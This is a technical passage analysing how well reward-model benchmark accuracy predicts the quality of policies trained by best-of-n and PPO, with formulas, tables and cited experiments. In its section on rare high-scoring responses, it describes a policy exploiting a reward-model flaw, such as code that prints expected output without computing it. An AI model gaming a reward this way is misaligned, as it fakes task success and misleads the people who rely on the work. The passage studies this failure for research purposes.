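Earlier work had found some evidence of such a plateau. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods across many datasets and evaluations, and tested whether improved reward models help. According to Malik and colleagues, it found that reward models that differed on accuracy benchmarks performed similarly well in PPO.

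The PPO results in RewardBench 2 don't show whether math accuracy predicts math results. The appendix gives only each policy's average across the test sets, so readers can't correlate accuracy in a category with results in the same category. Two policies that both average 60 could differ widely, with one better at math and the other at following instructions. The authors must have the separate scores, because they averaged them, and publishing them would allow a category test with 17 varied reward models.

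### Reward models that don't fit the policy

The five remaining reward models had high scores but produced poor policies. Three of them started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Both families derive from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B but differ in their later training. One of the three had the highest benchmark score of all 17 (72.9) and the highest best-of-n result (56.4), but the policy trained with it improved by only 0.4 points over the starting policy.

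The appendix lists two reward models trained with the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs but from different starting models, one Llama-based and one Tulu-based. According to the domain scores listed for those recipes, the Llama-based model was more accurate in all six domains, by 1.6 (Math) to 17.4 points (Ties). It did slightly better under best-of-n (54.7 compared with 53.6) but worse under PPO (56.4 compared with 59.5).

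The other two mismatched reward models started from Tulu but were trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. Their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5. The Skywork data produced lower accuracy on Factuality, the domain that best predicted results under best-of-n, but this does not explain the policy scores. The reward model with a score of 49.8 was less accurate than both in every domain, including Factuality, yet its policy reached 60.2. No positive weighting of the six category scores would have ranked these reward models in the order of their policies' scores.

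Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own policy's family instead of downloading the reward model. They repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker KL penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05), and the gap remained. But the finding comes from five runs with one starting policy, and it needs repeating with other families.

In the best-of-n tests, the Llama-based reward models chose among responses that Tulu 3 8B SFT had written, and they chose better than any other reward models. They were therefore good judges of what the policy wrote before training, so the problem, whatever it was, arose during PPO.

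### DPO and human votes

Frick and colleagues used human judgments to measure the results of training. They trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a fixed set of response pairs to make the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each of nine reward models, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the preferred one, and a response of randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. Training on each reward model's pairs separately produced nine policies.

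These policies were tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and 12,190 votes were collected in six days. On a common scale calculated from the votes, the untrained model scored 1178 and the nine policies scored between 1172 and 1216, with margins of error of about 10 points either way. Four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained model.

Of the five test sets with checkable answers, math was the best single predictor of the votes. Calculated from the published tables, the correlation between accuracy and the policies' scores is 0.75 for MATH, 0.49 for knowledge, 0.41 for code, 0.16 for instructions and 0.15 for science. The votes covered whatever people had asked, and the paper has no separate scores for math questions. The result therefore suggests that math accuracy is a good sign of a good general-purpose reward model, but it doesn't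 show whether math accuracy predicts math results.

Even the correlation of 0.75 is uncertain, because with nine reward models its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The ranking of the categories also changes with the test data. On the half of the benchmark that tests for correct answers, accuracy on math prompts predicts the policies' scores better than accuracy on coding prompts. The other half measures human preference, using 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena sorted by type of prompt. On those votes, accuracy on coding prompts correlates with the policies' scores at 0.79 and accuracy on math prompts at only 0.57.

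Frick and colleagues also combined the categories, and found that a reward model's weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any category in which its reward model is weak, but accuracy on coding prompts alone predicted the votes about as well. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. Frick and colleagues had chosen the nine reward models from the high scorers on RewardBench, which left little variation for it to explain.

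These results don't carry over to PPO, as the authors warn. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* explains that in PPO the policy learns from responses it writes during training, whereas DPO uses existing pairs. The reward models in this experiment scored only responses from the original language model, as they do in best-of-n sampling. They did not score the unusual responses that a policy may drift towards under PPO.

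### General quality and category-specific skill

Unmatched correlations are often high in these experiments, which suggests that reward models differ in a general quality that helps in every category. A simple model makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. Suppose that a reward model's accuracy on category c is the sum of its general quality g and a skill s_c specific to that category, and that its result on c is the same sum plus noise. If g varies across reward models with variance G, each s_c independently with variance S, and the noise with variance N, then

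```
matched correlation   = (G + S) / sqrt[(G + S)(G + S + N)]
unmatched correlation =    G    / sqrt[(G + S)(G + S + N)]

unmatched / matched   = G / (G + S)
```

The noise cancels in the ratio, so the ratio estimates the share of the variation in accuracy that comes from general quality. In the flipped-label experiment, it is 0.519/0.645, or about 80%, for best-of-n and 0.380/0.408, or about 93%, for PPO. In the table for the nine reward models in Preference Proxy Evaluations, it is 36%. The model is crude because some real categories, such as knowledge and science, overlap more than others, but it allows the experiments to be compared.

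If PPO were merely noisier than best-of-n, the matched and unmatched correlations would both fall in proportion, and their ratio would stay at 80%. With a matched average of 0.408, the unmatched average would then be 0.33 instead of the observed 0.38. This suggests something other than noise, such as interference between categories, but ten PPO runs are too few to establish a difference of 0.05.

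The share of general quality depends heavily on which reward models are compared. If G and S are equal, the share is 50%. If adding some very bad reward models makes general quality vary three times as widely, G becomes nine times as large and the share rises to 90%. This probably explains why five benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.98 across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, since three of those models were deliberately bad.

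Developers don't usually consider reward models that bad, and among good ones, higher accuracy in one category can even go with lower accuracy in another. Malik and colleagues list the most accurate reward model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and preference data. Across these, accuracy on Factuality and accuracy on Focus have a correlation of -0.46, because the Tulu data helped with Factuality and the Skywork data helped with Focus. The starting model mattered more for math, where a 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Qwen reached 71.6% and the best 70-billion-parameter one reached 69.9%. A team choosing from a list like this would learn much more from category scores than the flipped-label experiment suggests, at least for best-of-n.

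*Personalized RewardBench* nearly removes general quality as a factor by pairing two good answers, only one of which suits the user who asked. Human raters gave both kinds of answer average marks of 4.3 or more out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's own criteria, the preferred answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. General skill helped little. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which tops the RewardBench 2 ranking with 84.1%, scored 67.0% on the lifestyle questions, while a much smaller model from the same series scored 70.8%. The benchmark's correlations with policy results are weak, as one would expect if general quality accounts for most of the predictive power of other benchmarks, but they come from very few reward models.

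## Why can a reward model be accurate on a category and still train a poor policy for it?

A reward model that ranks a category's test pairs well can still train a poor policy for that category, even if the policy trains on nothing else and other categories can't interfere. Accuracy measures how many pairs the reward model gets wrong, but not how bad each mistake is. It also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which matters for PPO but not for best-of-n.

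### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Suppose a policy can write four responses to a coding prompt, A, B, C and D, and only D solves the problem. Reward model P swaps the two worst responses in its ranking, and reward model Q swaps the two best.

| Response | Gold reward | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 2 |

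The four responses form six pairs, and each reward model gets one pair wrong, so both have an accuracy of 83%. If best-of-4 chooses among these responses, it picks D when using P and loses no gold reward, but picks C when using Q and loses 8 points. C's gold reward of 2 is below the 3.25 average for a random pick, so the NDR for Q is (2 - 3.25)/(10 - 3.25), or -0.19.

Q's error lowers the gold reward much less when Q has fewer responses to choose from. If the policy offers two of the four responses at random, the average gold reward is 5.83 when choosing by the gold reward, 5.67 when choosing by P, and 4.5 when choosing by Q, which is still better than a random pick. C and D appear together in only one of the six possible pairs, so Q's error lowers the average by 1.33 points. When the policy offers all four responses, C and D always appear together, and the error lowers the gold reward by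 the full 8 points.

### When the errors are random noise

Accuracy would be enough to predict regret if reward models made errors at random. Wen and colleagues analysed the case where the proxy score r is the gold reward r\* plus independent noise z, and both follow normal distributions:

```
r = r* + z,    r* ~ N(0, s²),    z ~ N(0, t²)

ρ = correlation of r and r* = s / sqrt(s² + t²)
```

The accuracy has a simple formula, although they judged its integral too complex to solve analytically and computed it numerically. For two responses, let U be the difference between their gold rewards and W the difference between their proxy scores, each divided by its standard deviation. U and W also have correlation ρ, so W = ρU + sqrt(1-ρ²)·V, where V is a standard normal variable independent of U.

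Now plot (U, V) as a point in a plane. Because U and V are independent standard normals, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The proxy ranks the pair wrongly when U and W have opposite signs. The lines U = 0 and W = 0 cross at the origin at an angle of arccos(ρ), so the wrong rankings fill two opposite wedges of that angle, out of a full turn of 2π. This gives

```
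accuracy = 1 - arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π
```

A response with a high proxy score probably has a high gold reward, but it probably also had lucky noise. On average, its gold reward is only a fraction of its proxy score:

```
average of r* given r  =  s²/(s² + t²) · r  =  ρ² · r
```

So if optimisation raises the average proxy score by some amount, the gold reward rises by ρ² times that amount. Wen and colleagues use this fraction to measure over-optimisation. It differs from the NDR, which in this model is ρ for best-of-n, for any n.

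| Accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real (ρ²) | NDR under best-of-n (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

For example, suppose that s and t are both 1, which gives an accuracy of 75%. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so choosing the best of 16 by proxy score raises that score by 2.50 on average but raises the gold reward by only 1.25. Choosing by gold reward would have raised the gold reward by 1.77, so choosing by proxy score achieves 71% of that gain.

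If all errors were of this kind, a developer could work out the NDR for a category from its accuracy alone. More optimisation would never reduce the gold reward, because ρ² is positive. Swapping which of the two reward models is the gold one wouldn't change the NDR, because ρ would stay the same.

Real reward models do not follow these rules. In the best-of-n experiments of Wen and colleagues, the gold reward hardly dropped with more optimisation when the gold model was trained on clean labels, but fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Some pairs of gold and proxy models had similar accuracy but very different over-optimisation, and swapping the two models' roles often changed the NDR.

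Wen and colleagues attribute the outliers to other forms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide when people optimise for it. Some of the mismatch with their predicted curve may have a simpler cause, which is that they normalised the rewards before estimating the real share of the gain. If this gave the gold and proxy rewards the same spread, the expected share is ρ instead of ρ², or 0.71 instead of 0.50 at 75% accuracy. That would shift the whole curve, but it wouldn't explain why pairs with similar accuracy differ.

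The same thing happens with reward models that developers use. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with several public reward models. Three of these had almost the same accuracy on the policy's own responses (70.0%, 70.0% and 70.5%), but with all rewards on a common scale, the gold reward rose 55%, 54% and 38% as much as the proxy score, respectively.

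### Rare responses that score too high

Errors do the most damage on responses that are rare in the test data but have very high scores. Suppose that one response in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model, for example a program that prints the expected output without computing it. This exploit has the lowest gold reward and the highest proxy score, and the reward model ranks everything else correctly. The reward model's accuracy is then 99.8%, because only 0.2% of random pairs contain the exploit. Best-of-16 would pick the exploit on 1.6% of attempts, and best-of-1,280, which Wen and colleagues used, would pick it on 72%. PPO without a KL penalty would produce it every time if training found the policy with the highest proxy score.

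Wen and colleagues adapted their definition of regret from earlier work, including *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024). The general problem is in that paper's subtitle, "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". A short calculation for a single prompt shows what a guarantee would need besides low training error.

Let ε be the average size of the reward model's errors on the test data, measured in units of reward. Suppose that no policy under consideration makes any response more than C times as frequent as it is in the test data. The reward model then misjudges the average reward of each of these policies by at most C·ε. At worst, it underrates the best policy by this much and overrates its own favourite by the same amount, so

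```
J(best policy) - J(policy with the highest proxy score)  ≤  2·C·ε
```

For best-of-n, C is at most n if the test responses come from the policy itself, because drawing n responses can't make any of them more than n times as likely. Low error therefore guarantees low regret when n is small. PPO without a penalty has no such limit. In the example, it can make the exploit 1,000 times as frequent, which makes the guarantee useless. C would be limited for PPO too if every possible response had a reasonable share of the test data, but a language model can write far more responses than any test could cover. So however small the average error is, as long as it is above zero, a sufficiently rare response can still have a badly wrong score.

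A KL penalty helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. With penalty β, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). Suppose the exploit starts at one in a thousand and all other responses have equal scores. At β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in their main PPO runs, the exploit needs a lead of only about 0.35 points to make up half of the policy's responses. If it starts a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, the necessary lead only doubles, to about 0.69. A stronger penalty increases the necessary lead, but it does so equally for rare responses that really are better.

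These figures describe the end point of training, which developers may never reach. Most stop after a few passes over the prompts, and a rare response gains probability slowly at first, so the speed of training also matters.

### Correct rankings with flat scores

Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO and RLOO, raise the probability of responses with above-average scores. The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each response, where a higher logit means a higher probability. Training then changes the logit of response y at the rate

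```
rate(y) = π(y) · [r(y) - average score of the policy's responses]
```

Suppose a reward model ranks every answer to a math problem correctly but gives them all scores between 0.500 and 0.501. Its accuracy is 100%, but the term in brackets is never larger than 0.001, so the policy barely changes. Best-of-n with the same reward model would still pick the best sampled answer, because it uses only the order of the scores.

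Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to one prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses. They prove that the time training needs to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to V^(-1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The result applies to both the gold reward and the proxy score. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

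They also prove, for a simple policy with one logit per response, that a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy arbitrarily slowly while an almost completely inaccurate one trains it quickly. The inaccurate model gives one good response a high score and all the others low scores, ranking those others almost entirely in the wrong order. Their order hardly matters because the policy moves straight to the good response.

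Rescaling all the scores, as developers often do when they normalise rewards, doesn't solve the problem if a reward model separates fluent answers from gibberish by a wide margin but correct answers from nearly correct ones by a tiny margin. The normalised scores are well spread overall but still close together among the answers that a competent policy writes. Scaling also amplifies the noise from estimating gradients with a few samples. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling didn't change the trends.

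Their main experiment used the language model Pythia-2.8B, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on preferences labelled by ArmoRM. The five differed in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, whose response pairs came from the policy itself rather than from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts, which doesn't change the ranking of responses to the same prompt. They normalised all the rewards to a common scale, trained a policy on each with RLOO, and averaged the results over three runs.

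| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with flattened scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

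The flattened version of ArmoRM raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. This shows that an accurate reward model can be a poor one to train on, but the case is artificial because half of the prompts were designed to give almost no signal. The unaltered ArmoRM, which served as the gold reward, is better evidence. It had a lower reward variance than any of the five trained reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of those five raised the gold reward faster than training on ArmoRM itself, which corresponds to an NDR above 1.

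This advantage didn't last with longer training. The gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. Regret at a fixed divergence would therefore favour accurate reward models more than NDR does.

Razin and colleagues then correlated the properties of the six reward models with the increase in gold reward after the first of six epochs. They repeated the experiment with a smaller policy under three setups. The table gives the Spearman correlations. The last column uses the average of the reward variance and the accuracy on both kinds of responses.

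| Setting | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B, with a different gold reward | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Reward variance predicted the result well in the main experiment but hardly at all in one repeat, where the five trained reward models had similar variances. With six reward models per setting, even a correlation of 0.7 could be due to chance. The combined measure did better than variance alone in every setting, which makes sense because the reward has to change the policy and do so in the right direction.

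High reward variance doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In the experiments with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and always produced the largest increase in proxy score. With Pythia-1B as the policy, it raised the proxy score by 0.474 but the gold reward by only 0.108. GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which had lower variance and higher accuracy, raised the proxy score by 0.322 and the gold reward by 0.176.

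### Errors that help

Some reward errors improve the trained policy. Shang and colleagues analysed how individual reward errors affect policy-gradient training on a single prompt, and sorted the errors by their effect.

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can end up producing the bad response |
| A bad response that is more likely than the best one scores above average | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it for a long time |
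| A response has a wrong score that is still below average | Usually benign: the response loses probability anyway |
| A very unlikely response has a wrong score | Benign for a limited time: the response has little influence at first |
| A mediocre response that is more likely than the best one scores too low | Beneficial: the policy doesn't get stuck on it |

The formula for the logits explains the surprising case, in which a reward error is beneficial. In one of the paper's simulations, the best response has a gold reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad responses with rewards of -1 share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0. With the gold reward, the logit of the best response therefore rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and that of the mediocre response at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The mediocre response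 gains eight times as fast because the policy already produces it ten times as often. The policy soon produces little else, so training has few chances to reinforce the best response.

Now suppose the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre response at -1, like the bad ones. The average falls to -0.9. The best response's logit rises at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the mediocre response's logit falls. In the simulations, the policy moved directly to the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes the responses have nothing in common, so training on one doesn't affect the logit of another. If the mediocre and best responses are similar, training towards one can also raise the other's logit.

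Seven pairs of responses in this example have different gold rewards, and the helpful proxy ranks only four of them correctly. It ties the other three because it gives the mediocre response the same score as each of the three bad ones. The policy thus trains faster with a proxy that is 57% accurate than with one that is 100% accurate. The same error can only hurt best-of-n, because the proxy can't tell the mediocre response from the bad ones when the best response isn't among the n candidates.

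The same effect can occur when a program checks the answers. Shang and colleagues added two formatting constraints to ordinary prompts and counted a response as correct only if it met both. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with either half a point for each constraint met or one point only for meeting both. Half-point scoring never ranks an incorrect response above a correct one, so it is perfectly accurate on pairs of correct and incorrect responses. But when one constraint was much easier for the policy at the start of training, half-point scoring could lead the policy to learn only that constraint. A response that meets only the easy constraint corresponds to the mediocre response in the simulation.

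The policy could learn both constraints from the all-or-nothing reward, but not reliably. In one setting where correct responses were rare at the start, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the constraints were about equally easy, the all-or-nothing and half-point rewards tended to work equally well. Half points sometimes worked even when one constraint was much easier, so the starting probabilities alone don't predict whether they will work.

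### Harm-aware accuracy

If some errors are harmless, a better score would leave them out. Shang and colleagues therefore proposed *harm-aware accuracy*. It uses the same test items as ordinary accuracy, each with one preferred response and one or more rejected ones, but it is more lenient:

```
an item counts as correct if

highest score of a rejected response  <  max{ score of the preferred response, A(x) }
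```

Here A(x) is the reward model's average score for the policy's own responses to prompt x, which the researchers estimated from ten samples. Suppose this average is 1.5, the preferred response scores 0.4 and the rejected one scores 0.9. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the rejected response scores below the average and training would make it less likely anyway. If the rejected response scored 2.0, both measures would count a mistake.

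Unlike ordinary accuracy, this measure depends on the policy, so computing it requires sampling from the policy and scoring the samples. This takes little compute compared with a training run. Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to test responses that the policy was likely to generate, but this didn't consistently help.

They tested the measure with the four policies and 13 reward models described earlier. The table shows the Spearman correlation of each kind of accuracy with the increase in gold reward. It also shows how much of the largest available increase a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest score. (All the figures are calculated from the rounded results in the appendix. In the paper itself, the correlations stay below 0.4.)

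| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, accuracy | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | -0.11 | 0.41 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | -0.21 | -0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better for the two Llama policies but made little difference for the other two. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it was within half a percentage point of ordinary accuracy for every reward model. This policy had not been trained to follow instructions, and its own responses probably scored so low that almost every test response was above their average.

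Both zero losses for the Llama policies come from the same reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which ranked second by ordinary accuracy and first by harm-aware accuracy. It trained the best policy in both cases, but one of the worst for OLMo-2-1B-SFT. With so few independent choices, the table doesn't show that choosing by harm-aware accuracy would usually give a better reward model.

Neither measure detected the worst failure. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward had an accuracy of 82.8%, which corresponds to an NDR of 0.86 by the random-noise formula. Training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with it reduced the gold reward by 1.95, while training with each of the other 12 reward models raised the gold reward by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT model preferred the trained policy's responses to the untrained policy's in only 0.9% of comparisons. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest accuracy (77.8%), raised the gold reward by 0.40.

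InternLM2-1.8B-Reward also damaged Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but it trained the best policy of all 13 when training started from OLMo-2-1B-SFT. Its ordinary accuracy was the same each time because the test pairs were the same. Its harm-aware accuracy was 85.0% for the Llama policy it ruined and 85.4% for the OLMo policy it improved the most.

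## Why does best-of-n keep categories apart while PPO mixes them?

The errors described so far harm results in the category where they occur. Under PPO, but not best-of-n, a reward model's chat scores can also change how well the policy does at math, because every category trains the same parameters. Wen and colleagues suggested this influence between categories as one reason category scores didn't match category results under PPO, but they didn't test it, and at least three other explanations fit their data.

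### Best-of-n decides each prompt separately

For a prompt x with sampled responses y1 to yn, best-of-n gives:

```
chosen(x) = the response among y1, ..., yn with the highest r(x,y)
J_math    = average of r*(x, chosen(x)) over math prompts x
```

No chat score appears in either line. If a developer replaced all of the reward model's chat scores with random numbers, its math results would not change. The same is true of the gold-trained comparison, so the math NDR depends only on the scores that the two reward models give to math responses.

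The unmatched correlations under best-of-n therefore can't come from the optimisation and must reflect the reward models' general quality. The only exception is when a developer uses the overall result to pick one n for all categories, because the chat results then affect the n used for math.

### The ideal KL-penalised policy separates too

One might expect mixing from any method that changes the policy's probabilities, but the objective with a KL penalty also splits into separate prompts. For one prompt x, it is

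```
sum over y of  π(y|x) · [ r(x,y) - β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]
```

The full objective averages this over all prompts, and each prompt's term contains only the probabilities of responses to that prompt. If a policy could set those probabilities freely, the best policy would be the one that maximises every term by itself. To find it, define

```
q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)
Z(x)   = sum over y of  π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)
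```

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the definition of q for r(x,y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

```
β · log Z(x)  -  β · KL( π(·|x) || q(·|x) )
```

The first part doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the best policy. The only scores q uses are those of responses to x.

Suppose two responses to a chat prompt are equally likely at the start, their scores differ by 1, and β is 0.5. The ideal policy then produces the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. Doubling all chat scores raises this to 98% but doesn't change how the policy responds to math prompts. Without a penalty, the ideal policy always gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt, regardless of the scores on other prompts.

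This separation requires a fixed β. Wen and colleagues use a formal definition of regret that limits the KL divergence instead. If that limit applies to the average over all prompts, larger chat scores make the best policy move further on chat prompts, so it can move less on math prompts.

### One training step on two categories

A language model can't set its probabilities for each prompt freely, because it computes all of them from one set of parameters, θ.

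A gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, giving how fast a quantity rises as that parameter increases. For each category c, let w_c be its share of the training prompts, p_c the gradient of the average proxy reward on c, and g_c the gradient of the average gold reward on c. A training step of small size η against the proxy changes the parameters, and hence the gold reward on category a, as follows:

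```
Δθ             =  η · sum over c of  w_c · p_c

change in J_a  ≈  g_a · Δθ
               =  η · sum over c of  w_c · (g_a · p_c)
```

The product of two gradients is their inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The part of the sum with c = a is the *own term*, the effect of training on a itself. The others are the *cross terms*, and a positive one means that training on c also helps with a. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats a negative inner product between two categories' gradients as a conflict.

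The formula describes plain gradient ascent. In practice, developers use optimisers that rescale the step for each parameter according to recent gradients, which come from all categories. The rescaling changes the sizes of the terms and adds another way for one category to affect another.

In a simple example, a policy has only two parameters, the step size is 1, and there are equally many math and chat prompts. Proxy A has the correct gradient for chat and a slightly wrong one for math. Proxy B is Proxy A with all its chat scores doubled.

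| Training reward | Math gradient | Chat gradient | Own term for math | Cross term from chat | Change in math | Math NDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | (1, 0) | (-0.5, 2) | 0.50 | -0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Proxy A | (0.9, 0.1) | (-0.5, 2) | 0.45 | -0.25 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| Proxy B | (0.9, 0.1) | (-1, 4) | 0.45 | -0.50 | -0.05 | -0.2 |

Proxy A produces most of the available gain on math, while proxy B makes the policy worse at math than it was at the start. Yet doubling the chat scores doesn't change the order of any two responses to the same prompt. The two proxies therefore have the same accuracy in every category on any test set, and best-of-n selects the same responses with either one.

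Proxy B doesn't look like a failure overall. By the same formula, the gold reward on chat rises by 1.9 in the gold run and by 4.1 with proxy B, so a developer who checked only the average would prefer B. (The gain on chat is so large because the formula assumes that reward keeps rising in a straight line, which holds only for small steps.)

### Interference and regret

The cross term of -0.25 also appears in the gold run. Chat training harms math there too, even though the gold reward is correct by definition. Interference of this kind isn't regret, because regret counts only what the proxy-trained policy loses compared with the gold-trained one:

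```
              sum over c of  w_c · g_a · (g_c - p_c)
1 - NDR_a  ≈  --------------------------------------
              sum over c of  w_c · (g_a · g_c)
```

The numerator contains only differences between gold and proxy gradients. Proxy A's chat gradient equals the gold chat gradient, so chat adds nothing to Proxy A's numerator, however strongly the two categories conflict.

Interference can still make regret look larger by shrinking the denominator, which is the gold run's gain. If proxy A trained the policy on math alone, its NDR would be 0.9. In the mixed run, its error on math lowers the gain by 0.05, which is 10% of the gold run's own term but 20% of the 0.25 that remains after the cross term, so the NDR falls to 0.8. If chat training helped math instead, the denominator would grow and the NDR would move closer to 1. A team that sees its math results fall during mixed training therefore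 can't conclude that the reward model is at fault, because the results might have fallen with a perfect one too.

### Category shares

The cross terms depend on how many training prompts each category has. Math makes up about 15% of the pairs in RewardBench, so its own term had a weight of only about 0.15 when Wen and colleagues trained on all the categories together.

With a math share of 15% in the two-category example, the gold run reduces the gold reward on math by 0.275 and proxy A reduces it by 0.290. Dividing proxy A's loss by the gold run's gives an NDR of 1.05, so proxy A appears to beat the gold reward although it made math worse. The gold run improves math only if math makes up more than a third of the prompts. These gradients are invented, so they don't show that this happened in the experiment, but it clearly could happen to a small category.

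### Reward scale and normalisation

Proxy B's chat scores are wrong only in scale. Ordinary reward-model training can produce such differences in scale because the Bradley-Terry loss fits the gap between two scores to the log-odds that annotators prefer one response. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer the same response in a typical math pair, but only 60% do in a typical chat pair. A perfectly fitted reward model then has typical gaps of 4.6 on math and 0.41 on chat, a ratio of about 11.

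Label noise changes this ratio. If a researcher flips 10% of the labels in both categories, agreement falls to 89.2% on math and 58% on chat, and the fitted gaps become 2.1 and 0.32, a ratio of 6.5. So the weight of each category during PPO may have differed across the ten reward models in the flipped-label experiment, even though labels were flipped without regard to category. Wen and colleagues trained the reward models with a penalty on squared scores, which discourages very large scores, but they don't report the spread of scores by category.

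PPO implementations usually rescale rewards or advantages. The *advantage* is the amount by which a response scored better than expected, and a larger advantage produces a larger update. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques subtitled "Tricks or Traps?", sets out the two common ways to normalise it:

```
per prompt:  (r - mean over responses to x) / (standard deviation over responses to x)
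batch-wide:  (r - mean over whole batch)    / (standard deviation over whole batch)
```

Many PPO implementations use the batch-wide form or apply it to parts of a batch, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *REINFORCE++* (2025) uses it without a value network, on batches of typically 1,024 or more, so the mean and standard deviation hardly vary from batch to batch. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) uses the per-prompt form, sampling a group of responses to each prompt and comparing them with one another.

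A batch-wide divisor rescales the scores in every category by the same factor, so it can't correct a difference in scale between categories. Suppose proxy A's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both categories. Proxy B's scores then have a standard deviation of 2 on chat and 1.58 over the whole batch. Dividing them by 1.58 reduces the harm to math from 0.05 to 0.03 but doesn't turn it into a gain. Per-prompt normalisation removes the doubling and makes proxy B identical to proxy A.

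However, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that per-prompt normalisation gives cases whose returns barely vary as much weight as those with the most to learn. The effect is limited when a program marks answers right or wrong. With up to 16 responses per prompt, the standard deviation of a group with both right and wrong answers lies between 0.24 and 0.5, so normalisation changes the relative weight of two such prompts by a factor of about two at most. The standard deviation of reward-model scores has no such lower limit, so when a prompt's scores are nearly equal, normalisation speeds up training but also magnifies meaningless differences.

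*Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model of the same name, compared per-prompt normalisation, minibatch normalisation and no normalisation, and found no significant difference. The comparison doesn't show whether the choice matters in mixed training, because it didn't combine categories scored by reward models of different scales. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) predicts that per-prompt normalisation helps while the training prompts are heterogeneous and brings little gain when only a few similar ones remain active.

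### One scale for each category

A compromise is to use one divisor per category. This removes differences in scale between categories but keeps the differences between prompts within a category.

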